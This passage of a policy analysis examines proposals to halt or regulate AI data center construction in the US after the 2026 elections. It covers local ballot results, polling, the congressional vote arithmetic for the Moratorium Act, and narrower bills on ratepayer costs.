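A state freeze does less to hold down electricity bills where states share a grid. Even if New Jersey banned every data center, new ones in Virginia would still raise its bills through the auction run by PJM, the grid operator the two states share. New York and Texas each have a grid operator that covers only that state, or most of it. A freeze in either state would hold down demand in its own market, and its residents would get most of the benefit. The case for federal action on bills is therefore much stronger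 in PJM than in New York. Even in PJM, Congress or federal regulators could change how data centers buy capacity without stopping construction in the 37 states outside it.

States also compete with one another through tax breaks, so a developer who wants a subsidy can avoid Maine's new law by going to another state. A federal rule against accepting subsidies would solve that problem without a freeze.

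Local freezes are least effective at slowing AI, which is Sanders's main purpose. A model trained in Texas works just as well in New York, so one state's freeze mostly changes where companies build data centers. To slow AI, a freeze would have to cover the whole country, and probably other countries too.

But if enough large states acted, developers could run short of good places to build. The Associated Press had called 34 races for governor by 6 November, and 12 of the winners support bans or moratoriums, according to ABC News, which cites the tracking project Data Center Watch. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton et al., 2026), an article from the progressive outlet More Perfect Union, counts only six, perhaps because it uses a narrower definition. It also cites an estimate that newly elected governors could pause about 41 percent of the data centers awaiting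 construction in the United States.

Much of that depends on Texas, where Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised to immediately halt approvals and construction statewide. Even the outgoing Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had paused new data center connections to the grid during an audit. In Wisconsin, Governor-elect David Crowley first opposed a moratorium but came to support one during the campaign.

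Not all of them will follow through. To impose a freeze, a governor needs either the legislature's support or a power that courts accept, and lawyers have questioned whether Hochul could pause permits by executive order. The Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey have instead announced frameworks for stricter accountability (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). A freeze in Virginia would matter more than one in almost any other state because of its huge cluster of data centers.

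### The ballot measures of 3 November

Voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centers on 3 November 2026, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) reports these results in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, an article for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

| Type of measure | Number | What voters did |
|---|---|---|
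| Full bans | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoriums, all in Maine | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval of large projects, and financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Advisory questions against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory questions in favor of data centers | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezonings and other steps toward building at particular sites | 6 | Rejected |
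| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

Only the result in Harwood favored data centers. Twenty of the 41 measures were bans or moratoriums, and nine were advisory. Many of the bans apply only to large sites. The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Grove City, Ohio, developers will need voters' approval for any project that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW, or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

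Published totals differ partly because some count places and others count measures. The 41 measures were in 38 cities, towns, townships and counties, because Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four separate rezonings. Ballotpedia had also found 38 measures by September, but that was a count of measures, made before others qualified for the ballot.

The total of 47 probably includes six votes from earlier in 2026. Supporters of limits won all six. In one, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose in April to require a public vote on certain large tax-financing districts, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). In another, Monterey Park, California, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, approved a permanent ban in June. Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, which would bring the year's total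 to 50.

Slade and colleagues' claim that 44 of 47 measures passed is misleading, because in 13 of the November contests opponents of data centers won when a measure failed. By Ballotpedia's figures, the side favoring limits won 46 of the 47 votes. Slade and colleagues also call all 47 measures moratoriums, though few were, and they write elsewhere in the article that all but one passed while eight were still being counted. The 44 may come from an incomplete count.

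All these totals are unofficial results from the week after the election. Montminy (2026) wrote in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a lobbying firm's analysis, that counties still had to certify them and that late ballots could change the margins slightly. Few outcomes seem likely to change, since Slade and colleagues found that 77 percent of the votes favored limits.

The places that voted are not a representative sample of the country. In Ballotpedia's September count, residents had put 31 of the 38 measures on the ballot by petition, and people rarely collect signatures against data centers where few residents object to them. More than half of the November measures were in Ohio. Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes in total. More than 110 million people voted in the 2022 midterms, so for every vote on one of these measures, there were probably several hundred voters with no such measure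 on their ballots.

The 13 rejected measures are somewhat better evidence of how widespread the opposition is, because a yes vote would have helped a data center or expressed support for one, and local officials had referred some of the measures to voters. But most of those places also had a dispute over data centers, which is why the question was on the ballot.

### Whether a majority of Americans want a national halt

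Sanders wrote in November that a majority of Americans want a data center moratorium. The polls make that plausible, but the best-known figure, Gallup's 70 percent from March 2026, measures opposition to AI data centers in people's own area. Slade and colleagues report that 70 percent "disapprove" of data centers, without mentioning location.

A national halt would have majority support only if most of the 70 percent who oppose a nearby data center in Gallup's poll also oppose data centers elsewhere. If three in ten of those opponents would accept one in another part of the country, support would be 49 percent, assuming that nobody who accepts a data center nearby wants a national halt.

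Opposition may have grown since 2025. In September of that year, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). That leaves at most 56 percent opposed, well below Gallup's figure six months later. But part of the change could come from the wording, since one question asked about welcoming a data center and the other about opposing its construction.

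A poll in Ohio comes closer to supporting Sanders's claim. Trapnell reports that in October 2026 Bowling Green State University found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. Ohio has voted comfortably for Republican presidential candidates in recent elections, so that support must include many people who don't usually agree with Sanders. If the rest of the country felt roughly the same way, he would be right.

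But Ohio is probably not typical. It has more than 200 data centers, and Sherrod Brown had made them a central issue in his successful Senate campaign. Ohioans also supported a temporary ban, whereas the Moratorium Act has no end date. The Act covers only AI data centers, would stop half-finished buildings and upgrades, and would ban exports of AI hardware. Some supporters of a pause would probably object to those provisions, just as Mills supported a moratorium but would not sign one that stopped the project in Jay.

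Support for a halt may also be widespread but weak. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads mentioning data centers, yet most voters did not consider the subject a top issue, according to ABC News. A candidate can therefore gain from opposing data centers without having to deliver a national moratorium.

A statewide vote would test public opinion better than the local measures have, because it would include people with no data center planned near them. Campaigners in Ohio tried to put one on the 2026 ballot, proposing a state constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 MW, but they missed the July deadline for collecting 413,487 signatures. They are now aiming for November 2027.

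## The bill's prospects in Congress and the narrower alternatives

A national halt has much less support in Congress than in the towns that voted against data centers in November. Early that month, the House version of the Moratorium Act reportedly had 20 cosponsors and the Senate version had none. Including Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders, that makes 22 of the 535 members.

### Who backs the bill

House support for the bill has grown slowly. At least eight members joined Ocasio-Cortez when she introduced H.R. 9442 in June, and by late August it had 14 cosponsors, all Democrats. Most belong to the party's left, such as Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Maxine Waters of California, but two represent Alabama. One of them, Terri Sewell, belongs to the New Democrat Coalition, a group of business-friendly House Democrats. In a press release, *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction*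 (2026), her office justifies the bill mainly by the demand that data centers place on water and other public resources, including in her district. Concerns about local resources may therefore win over members who are not persuaded by Sanders's warnings about AI.

At least two of the 14, Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey and Jesús García of Illinois, did not seek reelection. Adam Hamawy and Will Lawrence, the newly elected members who called for a moratorium on 17 November, could sign the bill next year, but that would only offset those two departures.

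Jim McGovern, a cosponsor of the Moratorium Act, is the likely chair of the House Rules Committee, which decides what amendments members may offer. As chair, he could block amendments designed to wreck the bill, but he could not bring it to the floor alone, because the Speaker usually decides which bills get a vote.

Frank Pallone would have influence earlier in the process because the House sent the bill to his Energy and Commerce Committee, which can hold hearings on it, rewrite it or ignore it. In June, Pallone said Congress should take "this political groundswell seriously with a data center moratorium", as Siegel (2026) reports in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*. But he was not a cosponsor in August. His complaints are about pollution, water and noise, so a version from his committee might drop the conditions about AI products and the companies' wealth. The Foreign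 Affairs Committee would have to consider the export ban separately.

Chellie Pingree, who was not a cosponsor in August either, endorsed a moratorium at the November press conference. Her subcommittee writes the yearly spending bill for the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency. She could try to use that bill to stop Interior from approving data centers on federal land, much as Congress once blocked offshore drilling. The restriction would not affect projects on private land, but President Trump could block it only by vetoing the whole bill.

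Sanders has no comparable ally in the Senate. The Senate referred his bill to the Commerce Committee in March, and the bill's record shows no action since. The committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, represents Washington State, where Amazon and Microsoft are based.

### What the Democratic leaders want

In the summer, Hakeem Jeffries, whom House Democrats have chosen as the next Speaker, declined to endorse Pallone's call for a moratorium. He said it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment", according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). The article describes the idea as "radioactive" even among members who worry about data centers' energy use. Jeffries's wording leaves him room to support a moratorium later, and the election has given him a reason to do so.

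Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, has asked for stricter rules on who pays for data centers, and in September he dismissed a Republican bill on the subject as "toothless." His support for tougher cost rules does not necessarily mean that he wants construction to stop.

Sanders complained at the bill's launch that his party's leaders were not taking AI "anywhere near as seriously" as they should, NOTUS reported. He suggested that Congress was slow to act because the industry was putting more than $150 million into campaign contributions and political action committees.

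Congress's first major vote after the election favored the industry. On 19 November the Senate voted 62 to 33 to pass the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for power plants, transmission lines and other energy projects. The act is also supposed to make data centers pay for the energy they use, according to ABC News. Schumer and 14 other Democrats voted for it. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it a major boost to the AI boom.

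Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, the Democratic senators from Oregon, held up the final vote while they sought amendments, including one to ban data centers on public land. The Republican majority did not allow a vote on the amendments. The bill may have lost some support because of public pressure. No Dirty Data Center Deal's *BAAJA Vote Tracker*, a page run by opponents of the bill, records 25 votes against it in the first procedural vote on 9 November and 33 at final passage.

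The House passed the bill on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against, and Trump signed it two days later. Jeffries and the other House Democratic leaders opposed it. In objections quoted by CBS News, they said it weakened environmental review and tribal sovereignty and did not guarantee more low-carbon energy. These are reasons to build power plants differently and don't commit the leaders to stopping data centers.

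### The votes a national freeze would need

Both versions of the Moratorium Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have to reintroduce them. The bills would get new numbers and start with no cosponsors. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that he expects a similar proposal in the new Congress but doesn't know "how much steam it will gain".

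After that, committees in each chamber would normally have to approve the bill, both chambers would have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it or Congress override his veto. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 260 House seats and Republicans at least 173, with two races undecided on 4 December. Democrats will also have at least 51 Senate seats, according to an election-night count in Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). Each additional Democratic seat would reduce the number of Republicans needed there by one.

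| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 51 | 16 |

House Democrats could lose 42 of their votes and still pass the bill. If as many Democrats opposed it as voted for the permitting law, it would get 214 votes, four short of a majority. The comparison is rough, because the permitting law also covered pipelines and renewable energy, and many of the members will be different. Still, a few dozen moderates could defeat the bill, and its known supporters make up only about a tenth of House Democrats.

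The large Democratic majority also weakens those supporters, because with 42 votes to spare, Jeffries can usually pass bills without them. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that in a narrowly divided House a small group can "wield a lot of influence". If Democrats had only five votes to spare, 20 members could refuse to pass anything until the Moratorium Act got a vote.

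The bill would be much harder to pass in the Senate. Mark Warner has called a moratorium "idiocy," and John Fetterman says he refuses to help China take the lead. If both voted no and every other Democrat voted yes, Sanders would need 11 Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Josh Hawley is the only Republican senator who has called for a federal moratorium.

Democrats could abolish the legislative filibuster with a simple majority vote. With 51 seats, they would need every Democratic vote, since the Republican vice president breaks ties. They could also try budget reconciliation, which requires only a majority, but its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A construction ban would almost certainly fail that test, though a tax on data centers might pass it.

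Ending the Senate filibuster would not get the bill past a veto, because an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even if every Democrat voted for it, which is unrealistic, supporters would need about one in six House Republicans and roughly a third of Senate Republicans. Unless Trump changes his mind, the earliest realistic date for a law like the Moratorium Act is 2029, after his term ends in January, under a president elected on a promise to sign it. By then many of the AI data centers now under construction would be running, and the bill would not shut them down.

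### Republicans and the president

*In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026) reports that Hawley became the first Republican senator to endorse a federal moratorium in November. His spokesperson told Merino that the moratorium should last until Congress passed "a bill of rights" guaranteeing taxpayers no rate increases. Only one item on the Moratorium Act's long list of conditions resembles that guarantee. If Congress passed it, Hawley would want construction to resume, but Sanders would still be waiting for federal approval of AI products and a way to share the companies' wealth.

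Hawley and Sanders could vote for the same freeze if the bill left out most of the conditions for ending it. Sanders would then lose most of what he wants from the bill. But Hawley has broken with his party on this subject before, as one of only two Republican senators who voted against the permitting law.

Other Republicans who sympathize with opponents of data centers mostly prefer to leave the decision to states and towns. Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because people in his state were "on fire" about data centers, according to Newsweek. Nancy Mace of South Carolina backed a moratorium in her own state, but she gave up her House seat to run for governor. Someone who thinks counties should decide for themselves has a principled reason to vote against a national freeze, because it would also block data centers in counties that want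 them.

Some Democrats take a similar position. After visiting the site of a planned OpenAI data center in August, Senator Raphael Warnock called for a moratorium across Georgia. He would lift it for projects that did not raise water or electricity bills, pollute, or depend on nondisclosure agreements and favorable deals for developers. Sanders could probably win Warnock's vote more easily than most, but Warnock's plan would let a project proceed as soon as it met his conditions, while under the Moratorium Act even a project that met every condition would have to wait until Congress ended the freeze.

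Trump wants more data centers built faster. He has said that only communities intent on being "backwards and poor" would resist them (Cohen, 2026, *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*). When he signed the permitting law, he promised "the biggest projects anywhere in the world" (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). He would therefore very likely veto any national freeze. But he has accepted that data centers should pay their own way, and he said he would have signed the Republican bill that Schumer called toothless.

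### What the races for Congress show

Edwards reports that, in a Newsweek analysis after the election, the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose their seats. Voters may have punished them for that support, but the same pattern would appear if voters had punished Republicans for other reasons.

Suppose that 100 members of Congress favor faster construction, 90 of them Republicans, and that another 100 are skeptical, 10 of them Republicans. If anger at the president defeats one Republican in five and no Democrats, 18 supporters and 2 skeptics lose their seats, even if data centers don't affect a single vote. One in five is close to the Republican losses in 2026, when the party won 173 House seats, with two races undecided, down from 220 in 2024. To isolate the effect of data centers, a researcher would have to compare Republicans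 in similar districts who took different positions on them.

Two races suggest that opposing data centers was not enough for a Republican to win. Mike Rogers supported a moratorium and lost the Senate race in Michigan. Jon Husted of Ohio, who sponsored the Senate bill to protect ratepayers, lost to Sherrod Brown, who made data centers a central issue.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause on data center approvals in September and still lost his race to Gina Hinojosa, whose campaign called the pause "a scam" that he would probably lift after the election. The state had lifted it by 27 November, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026). Voters may have cared about data centers but not believed Abbott, so his defeat doesn't show that the issue was unimportant.

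In *Tell Schumer and Jeffries*, a petition against the permitting law, MoveOn credits the backlash against data centers with much of the Democrats' success in Texas and says an NBC exit poll found that data centers were a major factor in people's votes. But people who gave that answer may have been planning to vote Democratic anyway. Showing that the issue decided a race would require evidence that many people switched parties or turned out because of data centers. Most voters nationally did not rank data centers as a top issue, so the issue probably decided only close contests in places with a disputed project.

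A representative who won by two points in a district with a planned data center will take the issue seriously if there is even a small chance that it was the reason an opponent lost. That helps explain why bills on electricity costs have drawn support from both parties. This concern creates less support for a national freeze, because the same representative can satisfy most voters who care about the issue by opposing the local project and making its owner pay for the power.

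### Three narrower bills on who pays

Several bills would let construction continue but protect other customers from its costs. The three that Tarnowski singles out differ mainly in how much they would require of a data center.

| | GRID Act | GRID Savings Act | Ratepayer Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A new data center needs at least 20 MW | A data center needs at least 150 MW | A state reviews how it allocates costs |
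| Who pays | The data center, for its own power supply | The data center, for the grid costs associated with it | Whoever the state decides |
| Protection for households | Strong | Moderate | Depends on the state |
| What the operator could still do | Build off the grid | Build on the grid | Build on the grid |

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the GRID Act in February. It would prevent new data centers of 20 MW or more from connecting to the public grid, so their owners would have to arrange a separate power supply. The owners would also have to disclose how much power they get from utilities and how much they expect to use.

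Off-grid data centers could not drive up capacity prices or leave other customers paying for unused power lines. Households could still lose a little, because the data centers could raise gas prices and, where the grid has spare capacity, would not help pay its fixed costs.

Of the three bills, this one would slow AI the most. Makers of large gas turbines had backlogs of several years in 2025, and a site with no grid connection needs spare generators in case one fails, so developers that could not get enough equipment would have to wait. But the richest companies could outbid others for turbines, so the delay would fall mainly on smaller competitors. People living near the sites could be exposed to more exhaust, as in Memphis. The bill also would not address Sanders's other concerns, such as jobs, the distribution of AI's profits and the safety of AI models.

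The GRID Savings Act would require data centers needing at least 150 MW to pay the grid costs associated with them. This requirement would apply to the 300 MW site proposed in Lysander, New York, but not to a 149 MW site, which could use as much power as about 120,000 average homes. Several sites of that size could together require the same new lines and power plants as one large site. Developers would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold unless the rules counted neighboring sites together, as the Moratorium Act's definition does.

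This bill would work well for a new substation or transmission line if regulators can assign its cost to one customer. It would do less about higher capacity prices, which households pay even when data centers cover their own share. To prevent that, Congress would have to make data centers cover the increase as well, or require them to bring new supply.

The act would hardly slow a company that can spend billions of dollars on a site. That makes it more acceptable to the industry than the GRID Act, but it would do almost nothing to achieve Sanders's main purpose. It would reduce water use, noise and pollution only where the added cost led a developer to build less.

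Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act is the weakest of the three bills. It would have required states to consider standards for allocating the electricity costs of data centers, but not to adopt them. Congress has used this approach since a 1978 energy law because states regulate retail electricity rates and many members want to leave them in charge. Newsweek overstates the bill's effect when it describes it as ensuring that technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment they need.

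Some states would have adopted strong standards, but probably only those already inclined to, such as South Dakota, which passed its own law in March. In a state that wanted to attract data centers, the bill might have changed nothing. It would not have met any of Sanders's aims by itself, not even the one on electricity bills.

Some Republican senators wanted to make Husted's data center bill a priority in September (Everett, 2026, *Some Republicans push to prioritize Husted data center bill*). Senate Democrats then blocked it, giving up a modest gain in the hope of a stronger law later. That strategy looks more likely to succeed now that they will control both chambers, but they still need at least nine Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. A compromise would probably fall between Husted's bill and the GRID Savings Act, with a binding federal rule for the largest sites and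 state discretion over the rest.

The new permitting law could make even that harder. Members who voted for it can say Congress has already made data centers pay for their energy, so supporters of another bill will have to show which data center costs households still pay.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has offered another alternative to a moratorium, a House resolution setting out a "data center bill of rights". Cohen presents it as a rival to Ocasio-Cortez's bill among Democrats who might run for president in 2028. Such resolutions state a position and do not bind companies, but a candidate who wants strict rules without a moratorium could base a platform on Khanna's.

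### Whether to pause first or write the rules first

The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, makes the main argument for regulating data centers rather than pausing their construction in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Brookings found that at least 100 localities had approved moratoriums by July. It accepts that a pause can give a community time to decide whether it wants a data center and on what terms. But it says the time is useful only if officials spend it gathering data, making companies disclose more, and working with residents and the industry. Otherwise, the same dispute resumes when the pause ends. It also warns that longer bans could threaten the digital economy if legislators draft them too broadly.

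Brookings recommends reporting or auditing requirements, agreements in which a developer promises specific benefits to a community, and enforceable protection for ratepayers in place of voluntary pledges. These measures, like the Moratorium Act's own reporting rules, don't require halting construction.

The AI Now Institute argues for a national pause because a data center affects people outside the community that approves it. One town can accept a project for the tax revenue while customers across the utility's territory pay higher bills, and a town that refuses may see the developer move next door. Each town therefore has a reason to accept a project that the region would be better off without, which the institute calls a collective action problem. A federal pause would remove the pressure on towns to compete for projects.

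The institute also wants a clause that would stop federal agencies from overriding state, tribal or local reviews of land use, water and utilities. The clause would protect a town that used the pause to adopt strict rules. But it would also make the bill harder to pass, since the House and the Trump administration have been trying to limit state and local power over AI.

AI Now has the better argument about electricity in regions where states share a grid, but not about noise or local water supplies, which a town can regulate by itself. But its argument supports a federal rule on costs at least as well as a federal pause. If data centers in every state had to bring their own power supply, developers couldn't avoid that cost by moving to another state.

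Brookings underestimates how hard it is to get strict rules while building continues. Companies have little reason to accept strict rules when they can build without them, and a large data center may be finished before a legislature has met twice. Once it is running, a town can no longer choose the site or refuse the tax break. New York's freeze is a useful compromise between the two positions because it applies only to large sites and requires the state to produce a study that answers many of the questions Brookings raises.

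A federal pause on the same pattern might last 18 months and cover only projects that had not broken ground. Meanwhile, federal officials would collect figures on power and water use, and Congress would write a rule on costs. Without a new law, the pause would end after the 18 months. Such a bill could attract Pallone, Warnock and perhaps Hawley, and it would avoid the worst losses on half-finished buildings. The president would still probably veto it, and it would give Sanders much less time to slow AI, because the largest projects already under way would continue.
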